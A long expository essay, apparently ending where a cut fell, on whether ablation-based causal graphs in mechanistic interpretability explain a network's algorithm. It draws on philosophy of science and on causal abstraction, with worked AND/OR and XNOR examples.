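# Whether ablation-based causal graphs explain the algorithm a neural network implements

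## What an ablation graph shows and what an algorithm adds

Mechanistic interpretability is the area of machine-learning research that studies how neural networks compute their outputs. A neural network is a program that turns an input, such as the start of a sentence, into an output, such as a guess at the next word, through a long series of simple arithmetic steps. An automatic training procedure sets the numbers that govern those steps, called weights, and a large model has billions of them. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) write that developers "specify how models learn, but not what they learn". For example, nobody writes down the steps by which the trained network gets from "The Colosseum is in" to "Rome".

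One common way to find out which algorithm a network implements resembles the lesion studies of neuroscience. Researchers switch off a part of the network and check whether the network's behaviour gets worse. They keep the parts that made a difference, draw them as a diagram with arrows, and often present the diagram as the algorithm behind the behaviour. Whether that description is accurate depends on what the diagram contains, and therefore on how researchers make it.

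### Networks as graphs

A computation graph represents the network as nodes, which compute values, and edges, which carry those values to later nodes. The value a node produces on a particular input is its activation. Most current language models are transformers, which are stacks of layers with two main types of part. Attention heads move information between positions in the text, so the model can use an earlier word when processing a later one. Multi-layer perceptrons, or MLPs, use many simple units called neurons to transform the information at each position separately. Every part adds its output to a running total called the residual stream, which every later part takes as its input. A researcher can therefore draw an edge from any part to any later part, not only to those in the next layer.

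The researcher chooses how finely to divide the network. The nodes may be whole layers, attention heads or single neurons, and each may get a separate copy for every word position. Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, note that fidelity to the model's computation does not determine which division to use. One of their graphs of GPT-2 Small, a 2019 language model that interpretability researchers still use as a test case, has about 32,000 edges.

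The full computation graph, with the arithmetic of every node filled in, reproduces the network's outputs perfectly, but it is useless as an explanation because it is just the network again. *The Quest for the Right Mediator* (Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2024) says that researchers want a smaller causal graph that keeps only the most important nodes, or whose nodes a person can interpret. Ablation is the usual way of making the graph smaller.

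### Four ways to switch off a part

Ablating part of a network means replacing its activation with an uninformative value while the rest of the network runs as usual. The choice of replacement affects what a researcher learns from the change in output.

With zero ablation, the researcher sets a part's activation to 0 and checks whether the behaviour survives without the part's contribution. But 0 has no special meaning inside a network. A neuron whose activation is normally near 3 may never come close to 0, in which case the later layers receive something unlike anything in training. Mean ablation uses the part's average over a dataset instead. This keeps the part's usual level and removes whatever was specific to the current input, though the average can also be a value that the part never produces. Resampling ablation uses the part's value on another input, drawn at random. This value is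 always realistic, and the researcher tests whether the behaviour depends on which input the part was processing.

In the appendix to *Causal scrubbing*, a 2022 paper on a method for testing interpretability hypotheses, Chan and colleagues use a toy case to explain why they prefer resampling. A network has three modules and normally uses the first two. It was trained with dropout, which randomly switches parts off, so the third module takes over whenever the second outputs zero. If a researcher zeroes the second module, performance barely changes, as though the module did nothing. If the researcher instead replaces its output with its output on a random input, the third module doesn't take over, the network uses the wrong value, and performance drops.

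In an interchange intervention, also called activation patching, the researcher gives a part the value it takes on a second, carefully chosen input while the rest of the network runs on the first. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) gives an example in which the researcher runs the model on "The Louvre is in", saves one part's activation, and then runs the model on "The Colosseum is in" with the saved value in place. If "Paris" becomes more likely, that part carries information about the landmark. If the saved value comes instead from an Italian sentence about the Colosseum, the same procedure locates parts that carry the language of the prompt.

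The drawback of this precision is that it misses parts that the chosen contrast doesn't affect. Zero and mean ablation catch more, including parts that matter for incidental reasons. Mueller and colleagues imagine a neuron that detects the word "dog". Ablating it may make the model less likely to prefer "is" to "are" after "dog", but that reveals very little about how the model handles grammatical agreement. A part's importance score therefore depends on the input and the replacement used. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (Méloux, Portet and Peyrard, 2026) formalizes this by treating the score as a random variable rather than a fixed property of the part.

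### From ablations to a circuit

A circuit is a subgraph of the computation graph that researchers hold responsible for one behaviour. For example, given the prompt "The war lasted from 1517 to 15", GPT-2 Small continues with a two-digit number greater than 17. Hanna, Liu and Variengien traced this behaviour, known as Greater-Than, by hand in 2023. Conmy and colleagues then automated the search for the relevant edges with an algorithm they named ACDC.

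ACDC starts at the output and works backwards. At each node it takes the incoming edges one at a time and replaces the value on the edge with the value from a corrupted prompt, one that does not call for the behaviour. It then measures how far the predicted probabilities have moved from those of the full network. The measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, D, a standard way of comparing two probability distributions. Write G for the full network, H for what remains of the graph so far, and H′ for H without the edge under test. ACDC deletes the edge for good if

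D(G‖H′) − D(G‖H) < τ,

where τ is a threshold that the researcher picks. A higher threshold gives a sparser diagram. On Greater-Than, ACDC kept 68 of the roughly 32,000 edges, and the earlier manual work had found all 68.

Researchers usually grade a circuit with a faithfulness score, which measures how closely it reproduces the full network's output when everything outside it is ablated. Because the score compares only outputs, a circuit can score well even if it describes steps that the unaltered network does not perform. In the three-module network, for example, zeroing the second module leaves a circuit of the first and third modules that performs almost as well as the whole network. But the unaltered network uses the first and second modules, so the circuit shows a route that the network does not normally use.

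### Which parts, what they compute, how the results combine

Even a circuit made of the right parts doesn't show what each node does. Conmy and colleagues describe a workflow in which researchers form hypotheses about the nodes only after the search has isolated the subgraph. The search considers only hypotheses under which paths "either matter, or don't matter".

Ablation directly establishes that a part is causally relevant, meaning that changing it changes the output. Finding out what the part computes is a separate task, as is finding out how the parts' results combine into the answer. Articulation means stating both. A compositional explanation also derives the network's behaviour from what the parts compute and how they are arranged, so that a reader can work out what the network will do without running it.

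In the Greater-Than case, the 68 edges show which connections are relevant to the task. Hanna, Liu and Variengien also reported that some early components respond to the "17" and that later ones raise the probability of years above it, which begins to describe what the parts compute. To explain the behaviour compositionally, one would have to show how the signal produced by "17" leads the later components to favour 18 over 16, and how "42" would lead them to a different cut-off.

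*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) makes much the same distinctions between causal relevance, causal role and the organisation of roles, and uses neuroscience to show how a researcher can mistake evidence of one for evidence of the next. When experimenters suddenly silence a certain region of a zebra finch's brain, the bird's singing breaks down immediately. When they destroy the region permanently, the singing suffers for a while and then recovers. Hu and colleagues' interpretation is that sudden silencing disrupts circuits downstream of the region, so although the region was causally relevant in the first experiment, the breakdown is poor evidence about what the region itself does.

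### Two units and one gate

Even in a very small network, knowing which units affect the output is not enough to identify the algorithm. In each of two networks, two hidden units, h1 and h2, feed a single output. Each unit is 0 or 1, with all four combinations equally likely. In the first network the output is h1 AND h2, which is 1 only when both units are 1. In the second it is h1 OR h2, which is 1 when at least one unit is 1.

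Setting h1 to zero in the AND network makes the output always 0, which is correct for three of the four combinations of h1 and h2, so accuracy falls from 100% to 75%. Setting h1 to zero in the OR network makes the output a copy of h2. This is wrong only when h1 was 1 and h2 was 0, so accuracy is again 75%. Zeroing h2 instead gives the same figures because the units are interchangeable.

| Units set to zero | Accuracy of AND network | Accuracy of OR network |
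|---|---|---|
| none | 100% | 100% |
| h1 | 75% | 75% |
| h2 | 75% | 75% |
| h1 and h2 | 75% | 25% |

A researcher who ablates one unit at a time will draw the same diagram for both networks, with two arrows into one output, each labeled with an effect of 25 percentage points. The diagram is correct, since both units matter, but it is consistent with two different algorithms.

Ablating both units at once distinguishes AND from OR, because the output is then stuck at 0, which is right three times in four for AND and one time in four for OR. Neuroscientists have used the same method on mice. Hu and colleagues describe experiments on a motor-planning area that mice have in each hemisphere. When the experimenters briefly silenced one side, its activity pattern recovered quickly. When they silenced both sides, it did not recover before the end of the trial's delay period. It took both results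 to suggest that the two sides are partly redundant and that each can restore the other.

Even the double ablation depends on the replacement value. Resampling one unit instead of zeroing it leaves 75% accuracy in both networks, as before. Resampling both units replaces the true answer with the answer to a random input. AND outputs 1 a quarter of the time and OR three quarters of the time, so the chance of a match is 1/16 + 9/16, or 62.5%, for both gates. The double ablation therefore distinguishes the gates under zeroing but not under resampling. The accuracies are equal because exchanging 0 and 1 throughout turns an OR gate into an AND gate, and resampling draws 0 and 1 equally often.

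A full table of interventions shows which function of h1 and h2 the network computes. The table records the output when the pair (h1, h2) is set to 00, 01, 10 and 11. AND gives 0, 0, 0, 1 and OR gives 0, 1, 1, 1. If AND and OR are the only candidates, one interchange is enough to tell them apart. When the network runs on 00, giving h1 the value 1 from another input changes the output if the function is OR, but not if it is AND. But there are sixteen possible functions of two binary inputs, and it takes all four rows to identify one of them.

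Trained networks could easily contain such gates. ReLU, a common operation in them, replaces negative numbers with 0, so ReLU(h1 + h2 − 1) computes AND and 1 − ReLU(1 − h1 − h2) computes OR. Conmy and colleagues built a one-layer transformer around the OR formula and ran ACDC on an input where both units were 1. ACDC recovered only one of the two units. It removed the first edge it tested because the other unit kept the output at 1, and it then had to keep the remaining edge to preserve that output. In this case the diagram omits one of the gate's inputs as well as the gate itself.

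Using both noising and denoising, which Heimersheim and Nanda distinguish, is a partial remedy that takes less work than the full table. Noising puts corrupted values into the clean run, and denoising puts clean values into the corrupted run. If both units are 1 on the clean input and 0 on the corrupted one, noising either unit alone changes the output of an AND gate, but an OR gate's output changes only when both are noised. Denoising either unit alone restores the output of an OR gate, but an AND gate needs both.

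*Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) turned this into a rule for sorting edges. Edges that only noising finds belong to AND gates, edges that only denoising finds belong to OR gates, and edges that both find belong to what the paper calls ADDER gates, where the contributions add up. *Navigating by Old Maps* (2026), a study of how circuits change in later training, uses the same rule. The rule recovers something about how results combine, with little extra work, but it covers only one contrast between inputs at a time, has only three labels, and doesn't show what the combined signals represent.

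### Why the full table is out of reach

A language model has too many combinations of components to test them all. A network with n neurons has 2ⁿ subsets of neurons to ablate. GPT-2 Small has 32,000 edges, which form about 512 million pairs, and the number of all possible subsets of edges has more than nine thousand digits. Even testing single edges takes a lot of compute. Exact scoring requires two runs of the network per edge per input, and Méloux and colleagues had enough compute to do it for only one task on GPT-2 Small. Chen and colleagues grant that testing combinations would in theory uncover every OR gate, but they reject the approach as computationally intractable.

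Researchers also have to consider redundancy, because they have found backup heads in language models. These are attention heads that start doing a job when ablation disables the head that normally does it. Heimersheim and Nanda suggest thinking of them as OR gates. Backup heads usually compensate only partly, so single ablations still identify many of the original heads but understate their importance.

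A larger obstacle is that the components of a real network don't come labelled as h1 and h2 did. The example stipulated that each unit was a variable with two values, so there were four rows to fill in and the meaning of each was clear. An attention head's output, by contrast, is a long list of continuous numbers. Many neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated things. Mueller and colleagues give the example of a neuron sensitive to capitalised words, animal names and one-digit numbers. The quantity that matters may be a weighted mixture of many neurons, called a direction, rather than the activation of any single neuron, and there are infinitely many directions to try.

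Before filling in a truth table for a real network, a researcher has to propose which activations, or which directions in activation space, represent each variable. The function that assigns them is called an alignment map, and ablation does not provide it. Causal abstraction, a family of methods that check a stated algorithm against the network by intervening on both, starts from an alignment map.

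### Is a complete graph an algorithm?

Researchers disagree about how much remains to be explained after the causal analysis. Mueller and colleagues hold that an "algorithm" is "essentially equivalent to a complete causal graph" of how a model will generalise. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) takes a related position, treating computational explanation as a kind of causal explanation. Hu and colleagues take the opposite view. They hold that showing a component is causally relevant only locates it, and that the same intervention effect may fit several accounts of what the component does. Part of the disagreement is over the word "graph". A formal causal model includes the functions that fix each variable's value, as well as the variables and arrows. The AND and OR networks are therefore different causal models with the same diagram,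 and someone who shares Mueller and colleagues' view can call them different algorithms. That still leaves the question of whether a set of functions that correctly predicts every intervention also explains the computation, or whether an explanation has to be something a person can follow. The glossary of *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) shows how unsettled this is. It points to formal definitions of a causal graph, an alignment and an interpretation, but lists "N/A" as the definition of "mechanistic explanation", which it describes as a symbolic algorithm that we can understand.

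## What philosophers of science require of an explanation

Philosophers of science use a flagpole as a standard test case for what makes a good explanation. Anyone who knows the length of its shadow and the angle of the sun can calculate its height, but the shadow isn't the reason the pole is that tall. A sailor can likewise predict a storm from a falling barometer, but the barometer doesn't explain the storm. The entry on mechanistic explanation in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science uses such cases to argue that explaining something requires finding its causes, not just predicting it successfully.

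An ablation graph concerns causes, but the main philosophical accounts differ over what else it needs to explain the algorithm. The Greater-Than diagram, which has 68 edges, is a convenient test case for these accounts.

### Difference-makers

On the philosopher James Woodward's interventionist account, a cause is something that makes a difference when it changes. According to Millière and Buckner's *Interventionist Methods for Interpreting Deep Neural Networks*, X is a direct cause of Y if and only if some possible intervention on X would change Y, or the probabilities of Y's values, while every other variable stays fixed. On this account, explaining Y means finding such causes and using them to work out what would have happened if things had been different.

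The definition requires only that some intervention would change the output, but an ablation tests a single one. A change in the output therefore establishes causal relevance, while an unchanged output establishes very little. For example, ACDC deleted one input of the OR gate even though that input was a cause. An interventionist therefore has more reason to trust the arrows ACDC keeps than its deletions.

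The 68 edges also help with only one sort of what-if question. A reader can use them to predict that GPT-2 Small's output will shift if a given edge carries its value from the corrupted prompt, but not which years the model would favour if the same edge carried its value from "The war lasted from 1542 to 15". The diagram identifies real difference-makers, so the interventionist account doesn't reject it, but the account implies that a diagram that supported the second kind of prediction would explain more.

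Geiger, Harding and Icard work within this account in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*. They hold that computational explanations are distinctive because they use a computational model to pick out the causal structure that matters. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computation in Physical Systems* gives an example that shows why computation should require causation. A rock warms up in the morning sun. If someone labels its successive temperatures 0, 1, 0, 1, its history matches that of a NOT gate that keeps receiving its own output. But the sun, not the previous temperature, causes each rise, so on a causal account the rock doesn't implement the NOT gate. A neural network easily meets this causal requirement because its earlier activations cause its later ones.

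Geiger, Harding and Icard name Gualtiero Piccinini, and Anna-Mari Rusanen and Otto Lappi, as philosophers who deny that computational explanation is causal, but both denials are more limited than this suggests.

In *Computing Mechanisms*, Piccinini (2007) objects that causal explanation alone doesn't separate a system's successes from its failures. Suppose that GPT-2 Small continues "The war lasted from 1517 to 15" with "12". Its activations caused "12" in the same way that other activations would have caused "23", so a purely causal graph treats the two outputs alike. To call "12" a mistake, one has to hold that some part of the network has the function of finding a later year. Piccinini's own account adds functions and organisation to causal explanation. According to *Review of Physical Computation*, his 2015 book, which Geiger, Harding and Icard cite, treats computational explanation as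 a special case of mechanistic explanation. Nobody designed the parts of a language model, so it is harder to say what they are for than it is with the parts of a calculator.

In *On The Scope of Mechanistic Explanation in Cognitive Sciences*, Rusanen and Lappi start from the neuroscientist David Marr's three levels for describing information-processing systems: what a system computes and why, the algorithm it uses, and the physical implementation. They argue that explanations at the top level track formal dependencies between tasks and their requirements. For example, the Greater-Than task itself requires any system that solves it for every start year to have information about the year's last two digits, however the system is wired. *Limitative Computational Explanations* adds explanations of why some problems have no computational solution, which are also hard to treat as causal. But Rusanen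 and Lappi grant that an explanation of how a particular system carries out a computation is causal, so their dissent barely affects the question of which algorithm a given network runs.

### Parts, activities and organisation

Peter Machamer, Lindley Darden and Carl Craver set out the mechanist account in an influential 2000 paper, and William Bechtel developed a similar one. On this view, explaining a phenomenon means identifying the parts that produce it, their activities and their organisation. Rabiza (2024), in *A Mechanistic Explanatory Strategy for XAI*, applies Bechtel's version to neural networks in three steps. Decomposition breaks the system into parts and its task into operations, localisation matches the operations to the parts, and recomposition puts both back together in a working model.

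ACDC does some of the decomposition, since the researcher chooses heads and layers as the parts and the search discards most of the connections between them. The result shows where in the network to look, which people often call localisation, but localisation in Bechtel's sense requires identifying an operation and assigning it to a part. ACDC can show that an edge matters to Greater-Than without showing whether the edge carries the start year, a signal that the sentence concerns dates, or something with no simple description.

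Even locating every part of a network would not show how the parts are organised. Psychologists test infants and animals with a task in which the subject sees two pairs of objects and judges whether the pairs show the same relation. The right answer is "yes" if both pairs match or both mismatch. Suppose researchers correctly identify one unit in a network that is 1 when the first pair matches, and another that is 1 when the second pair matches. These labels don't specify how the network combines the two units. A network that outputs 1 whenever the units agree solves the task, but one that outputs the AND of the units wrongly answers "no" when both pairs mismatch.

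The philosopher William Wimsatt's distinction between aggregates and mechanisms generalizes this point. The mass of a sandpile is the sum of the masses of its grains, in any order, whereas a clock works only if its parts stand in the right relations. The losses in the two-unit networks didn't add up the way the masses of grains do. The loss from zeroing both units was smaller than the sum of the two separate losses for AND, and larger for OR. Readers of a diagram that gives each part an importance score may wrongly assume that the scores can be added.

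Rabiza's example of recomposition is a 2021 study of InceptionV1, an image-recognition network, by Cammarata and colleagues at OpenAI. They traced how neurons that detect curves get their inputs, sorted the earlier neurons into families, and arrived at a short account in which simple edge filters feed line detectors, which feed curve detectors. They then set the weights of a blank network by hand according to that account. The artificial curve detectors responded to synthetic test images much as the trained ones did. Similar responses alone would be weak evidence, because a different algorithm could produce them. The evidence is stronger here because the hand-built network copied families and connections that the researchers had already traced in the trained weights.

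Rabiza calls recomposition an optional stage. That is compatible with the mechanists' demand for organisation if "recomposition" means building a model that runs. Researchers can describe how the parts work together without building such a model, but building one is a good way to check whether the description leaves anything out.

### Does the part belong to the mechanism?

Craver also proposed a test, mutual manipulability, for whether a part is a component of a mechanism. The part passes if intervening on it changes the behaviour of the whole and intervening on the behaviour of the whole changes the part. In a neural network, ablation tests the first condition. To test the second, a researcher would change the start year from 17 to 42, or switch to a prompt unrelated to dates, and check whether the part's activation changes.

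Ablation graphs usually rest on the first half alone, so they can include parts that merely keep the network running. Zeroing a neuron whose activation is close to 3 on every input may ruin the output on Greater-Than, but its activation stays the same whatever the task, so it looks more like background support. The second half alone would also include too much. Millière and Buckner imagine someone throwing block letters into a pond. With the right apparatus, an observer could work out the word from the ripples, but the pond doesn't use the ripples to do anything with the word.

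The test is controversial among philosophers. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science reports a charge by Michael Baumgartner and Alexander Gebharter that it is incoherent. Because a whole consists of its parts, nobody can change its behaviour without also changing some of them, so the change in a part is not an effect of the change in the whole. Interpretability researchers can mostly avoid this problem by changing the prompt, which is an ordinary cause of both the activations and the output. Still, passing the test in both directions shows only that a part belongs to the mechanism, not what it does there.

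### Four conditions and a list of virtues

*A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) draws on this literature to set four conditions for a valid explanation in the field. A model-level explanation concerns the network itself, not the surrounding software that picks words or calls tools. An ontic explanation refers to real entities in the network. A falsifiable explanation makes predictions that could turn out wrong. A causal-mechanistic explanation follows a continuous chain from cause to effect.

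The Greater-Than diagram meets the first three conditions. Its nodes are real parts of GPT-2 Small, and anyone can check on new prompts whether the 68 edges still reproduce the model's predictions. It falls short on the fourth because, although its arrows run all the way from the prompt to the output, whatever happens inside each node is a gap. An incomplete mechanistic explanation is called a "mechanism sketch", a term Piccinini and Craver apply to accounts that give the functions and leave out structural detail. An ablation graph does nearly the reverse, giving the structure and leaving out the functions.

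Ayonrinde and Jaburi also distinguish behavioural faithfulness, which requires an explanation to match the network's outputs, from explanatory faithfulness, which requires the explanation's intermediate values to match the network's activations layer by layer. Faithfulness scores for circuits measure behavioural faithfulness. Explanatory faithfulness is closer to being true to the computation, but it can't be tested on a bare diagram, which has no intermediate values to compare.

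For choosing between valid explanations, Ayonrinde and Jaburi's *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) offers a list of virtues, properties that the authors take to be signs of truth. Some have formulas. Co-explanation, for example, is

log P(x₁, …, xₙ | E) − Σᵢ log P(xᵢ | E),

where E is the explanation and the x's are observations. It is positive when E makes the observations more probable together than it would if they were unrelated. An account in which one comparison rule handles every start year could earn credit here, because success on 17 would then make success on 42 more likely. An explanation is hard to vary if no small edit improves log P(x | E) − k(E), its fit to the data minus its complexity.

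The table applies the whole list to an ablation graph with nothing written in its nodes.

| Virtue | Question | Ablation graph |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, descriptiveness | Does it fit the data, jointly and one observation at a time? | The pruned network does, if its faithfulness score is high |
| Precision, power | Does it make sharp predictions? | Hardly, for a reader who has only the diagram |
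| Co-explanation, unification | Does it tie observations together? | Weakly, since each behaviour gets its own graph |
| Prior probability | Is it plausible on background knowledge? | Varies by case |
| Consistency | Is it free of contradictions? | Yes |
| Simplicity | Does it need few entities, or a short description or program? | Few edges, but the count ignores the contents of the nodes |
| Fruitfulness | Does it predict new data? | Unknown until someone tries new prompts |
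| Falsifiability | Could a test refute it? | Yes |
| Hard to vary | Would a small edit make it worse? | Doubtful, since moving ACDC's threshold adds or drops edges |
| Lawfulness | Does it appeal to general principles? | No |

Ayonrinde and Jaburi consider the most important criteria for choosing between explanations to be simplicity, fruitfulness and being hard to vary. They assess a stronger kind of circuit explanation, which includes a high-level causal model, and still find it poor on unification, co-explanation and lawfulness. Researchers mostly study circuits one at a time, and few general principles predict which circuits a network will contain. Induction heads, which are attention heads that continue repeated patterns, are one partial exception because models reuse them across many tasks.

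### One correct decomposition?

All of this assumes that heads and layers are the right parts. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, question whether there is a single right set, which they call the "One True Decomposition". In neuroscience, a neuron's firing can be a simple activity within a memory mechanism and also a phenomenon with its own mechanism of ion channels, and neither level is the single correct one. They apply the same reasoning to sparse autoencoders, tools that re-describe a network's activations as combinations of a few "features". Depending on the settings, researchers get a small set of coarse features or a large set of fine ones. Williams and colleagues suggest that there may be no true set, although researchers often take this variation as a sign that they haven't found it yet. They would judge a decomposition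 by how well it supports causal understanding, prediction and intervention.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue that a network's behaviour on a given range of inputs has a unique idealised explanation, but that the best explanation to give someone depends on that person's concepts, purposes and need for precision. These claims are compatible if a single causal process can be usefully described at many levels of detail. In that case, two graphs for the Greater-Than task, one of whole layers and one of individual neurons, could both be right.

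This tolerance has a limit, because an output can't be both the AND and the OR of the same h1 and h2, however many levels of description there are. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) found that several explanations of the same small network can pass the available tests, but pluralism about levels doesn't automatically make them all correct.

### With and without the functions

The case for saying that a complete causal graph already is the algorithm becomes very strong once the graph includes the function at each node. Geiger, Harding and Icard write a causal model for the two-pairs task with four binary inputs, A1 to A4, and three further variables:

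B1 = XNOR(A1, A2)  
B2 = XNOR(A3, A4)  
C = XNOR(B1, B2)

XNOR gives 1 when its two inputs are equal and 0 otherwise. Anyone can run this model by hand on any input and under any intervention. For example, setting B2 to 0 makes C the opposite of B1. These three lines seem to describe the algorithm completely. The arrows without the functions would not, because they would also fit three ANDs or three ORs.

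A graph with unlabelled nodes still gives some understanding, though. Geiger, Harding and Icard describe a second model that gives the same answer as the first on all sixteen inputs. One intermediate variable, D1, again compares A1 with A2. The other, D2, calculates the final answer from all four inputs, and C copies D2. Setting B1 to 0 in the first model changes the output for half of the inputs, while setting D1 to 0 in the second never changes it. An ablation graph would therefore show two intermediate nodes leading to the output in the first model and only one in the second. Even without labels, the graph rules out a class of algorithms, but it can't distinguish between algorithms that share a layout.

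Including the functions doesn't guarantee understanding either. Millière and Buckner point out that writing out a large language model as one mathematical function would be useless for explaining its behaviour in a specific context. Ayonrinde and Jaburi compare interpretability researchers to a physicist who knows the fundamental particles perfectly but still can't predict the weather-like behaviour of the system they compose.

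Both sides should therefore accept the three XNOR lines as an explanation and reject bare arrows. They disagree about cases like the 68 edges with the full weight matrices attached. Someone who identifies algorithms with causal graphs can call that an algorithm, while someone who wants a person to be able to follow the explanation will say that almost all the explaining remains to be done. The first camp can reply that the algorithm is there but at too fine a level of detail, and look for a smaller model that behaves the same way under intervention. Causal abstraction formalizes that search.

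Some philosophers also require an explanation to say what its variables represent. Piccinini would not, since he holds that a system can compute without representing anything. Saying that B2 means "the two faces have the same expression" claims more than saying that it equals XNOR(A3, A4). Millière and Buckner list three common requirements for an activation to represent something: it carries information about that thing, the network uses the information, and the activation could misrepresent it. Ablation mainly provides evidence about whether the network uses the information.

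### Are prediction and control enough?

An engineer might object that if the 68 edges are enough to switch Greater-Than off, or to predict when it will fail, it may not matter whether philosophers would call the diagram an explanation. Several authors give this view some support. *A Communication-First Account of Explanation* (2025) treats explaining as something a speaker does for a listener, and argues that several familiar features of explanations arise from conversation together with the assumption that "because" communicates dependence. Rabiza notes that developers need detail to correct errors, while lay users may be better off with a simplified description. Neither concludes that explanation consists only of prediction and control, although someone could take that position.

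The barometer isn't a counterexample to this position, which requires control as well as prediction, because nobody can stop a storm by moving the needle. But the position gives no reason to prefer a true account to a false one that has done equally well so far. For example, a researcher who only ever used zero ablation on the three-module network would have no practical reason to doubt the circuit that relies on the backup module.

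That becomes a practical problem when conditions change. Geiger, Harding and Icard point out that people rarely want to explain only a fixed set of behaviours in one system at one time. They usually want to know what the system will do with new inputs, after further training, or on a task that nobody has fully defined. Suppose a child passes the two-pairs test with shapes and faces. If the child uses the XNOR algorithm and can tell an up arrow from a down arrow, the same algorithm should work when arrows replace the faces. A child who had memorised the answers would do as well on the original test but fail the new one.

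Some evidence suggests that the same holds for language models. Geiger, Harding and Icard cite 2025 work by Huang and colleagues, who located the variables of proposed algorithms inside models and used them to predict how the models would perform on altered versions of a task. In one task, the model must judge whether a price lies between two numbers, and an altered version might give the price in Turkish lira. The variables helped predict the models' behaviour on variants where other prediction methods could fail. However, Huang and colleagues had a proposed algorithm before they looked for its variables, and an ablation graph does not provide one.

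## Testing a stated algorithm by intervening on the network

Causal abstraction and causal scrubbing both start with an algorithm a researcher has written down. The researcher proposes which parts of the network correspond to which steps, intervenes on those parts, and checks whether the network behaves as it would if the proposal were true.

### Making the same swap twice

An introduction to causal abstraction from the Stanford AI Lab uses a network that adds three numbers. The hypothesis is that the network adds the first two numbers, stores the result as S, and then adds the third. On the input (1, 3, 5), this algorithm computes S = 4 and a total of 9. On (4, 5, 6), it computes S = 9 and a total of 15. Running the algorithm on (1, 3, 5) with the value of S from (4, 5, 6) gives 9 + 5 = 14.

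To test whether a certain hidden unit plays the role of S, the researcher makes the same swap in the network, running it on (1, 3, 5) while giving that unit its activation from the run on (4, 5, 6). An output of 14 is evidence for the hypothesis, and any other output counts against it. Neither of the original sums is 14, so the network can't pass just by adding correctly. This swap is called an interchange intervention, and the researcher performs it once on the network and once on the algorithm. An ablation study usually measures only how much worse the network performs, whereas here the researcher has to predict the exact output.

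Geiger, Harding and Icard state the general condition by treating both the network and the algorithm as causal models. A causal model M consists of variables, each with a set of possible values. Each variable also has a function that computes its value from other variables. Run(M) denotes the values that all the variables take when M runs. An intervention i replaces some of the functions, usually with constants, and M_i is the resulting model.

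Let L be the low-level model, here the network, and H the high-level model, here the algorithm. Two maps connect them. The map τ turns a complete set of network values into a complete set of algorithm values, and ω turns interventions on the network into interventions on the algorithm. The pair is an exact transformation if

τ(Run(L_i)) = Run(H_ω(i))

for every intervention i that ω covers. In other words, intervening on the network and translating the result must give the same values as translating the intervention first and then running the algorithm.

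In a constructive abstraction, each variable of the algorithm gets its own group of network variables and a function that computes its value from the group's activations. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2025) breaks this translation into three steps: drop the neurons that correspond to nothing in the algorithm, merge each remaining group into a single variable, and merge the many possible activations of each group into the few values the algorithm uses.

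### A network that compares two pairs

Geiger, Harding and Icard illustrate the definition with a small network that solves the two-pairs task. The algorithm is the three-line XNOR model, where B1 and B2 represent the two comparisons and C represents the answer.

The network has four inputs, x1 to x4, each 0 or 1, and two hidden layers of four units. The first layer computes

u1 = ReLU(x1 − x2), u2 = ReLU(x2 − x1), u3 = ReLU(x3 − x4), u4 = ReLU(x4 − x3).

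Because ReLU replaces negative numbers with 0, u1 + u2 is the size of the difference between x1 and x2. Call this p, and call the corresponding sum for the second pair q. The second layer and the output are then

v1 = ReLU(p − q), v2 = ReLU(q − p), v3 = p, v4 = q,

Y = ReLU(v1 + v2 − 0.99v3 − 0.99v4).

An output of 0 means "yes, the two pairs show the same relation", and a positive output means "no". If both pairs match, p and q are both 0 and so is Y. If both pairs mismatch, p and q are both 1, the sum inside the last ReLU is −1.98, and Y is again 0. If only one pair matches, Y is 1 − 0.99 = 0.01. The minus signs in the last line are essential because with +0.99, two mismatched pairs would give Y = 1.98, a wrong "no". A larger version of the network in Geiger and colleagues subtracts the same two terms.

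In the proposed alignment, u1 and u2 together represent B1, which is 1 when their activations are equal and 0 when they differ. In the same way, u3 and u4 represent B2. Y represents C, and the second layer doesn't correspond to any variable in the algorithm.

For an interchange intervention, we can use (1, 1, 1, 0) as the first input and (0, 1, 1, 1) as the second. The correct answer to both is "no", because each has one matching pair and one mismatched pair. We then run the network on the first input but set u1 and u2 to the activations they have on the second.

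| Run | u1 to u4 | v1 to v4 | Y | Algorithm (B1, B2, C) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First input | 0, 0, 1, 0 | 0, 1, 0, 1 | 0.01 ("no") | 1, 0, 0 |
| Second input | 0, 1, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 1, 0 | 0.01 ("no") | 0, 1, 0 |
| First input with B1 from the second | 0, 1, 1, 0 | 0, 0, 1, 1 | 0 ("yes") | 0, 0, 1 |

The swap combines two inputs whose answer is "no" and produces a "yes", as the algorithm does. If u1 and u2 had carried the final answer instead of a comparison of the first pair, the output would have stayed "no".

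One successful swap proves little, but this network is small enough to check every case. The output depends on the first layer only through p and q, and each is always 0 or 1, even when the activations come from different inputs. That leaves four cases, and the network agrees with the algorithm in all of them. The XNOR model is therefore a constructive abstraction of the network.

The algorithm still leaves out how the network computes the last line, C = XNOR(B1, B2). The network takes the difference between p and q and subtracts 99% of their sum, which can't be worked out from the XNOR model. This makes no difference while the inputs are 0 or 1, but the network's formulas also accept other numbers. If the first pair differs by 200 and the second by 1, both pairs mismatch and the answer should be "yes", but the network computes 199 − 0.99 × 201 = 0.01 and outputs "no". The algorithm matches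 the network exactly on the inputs that the alignment covers, but the match is not guaranteed on others.

### Scoring an imperfect match

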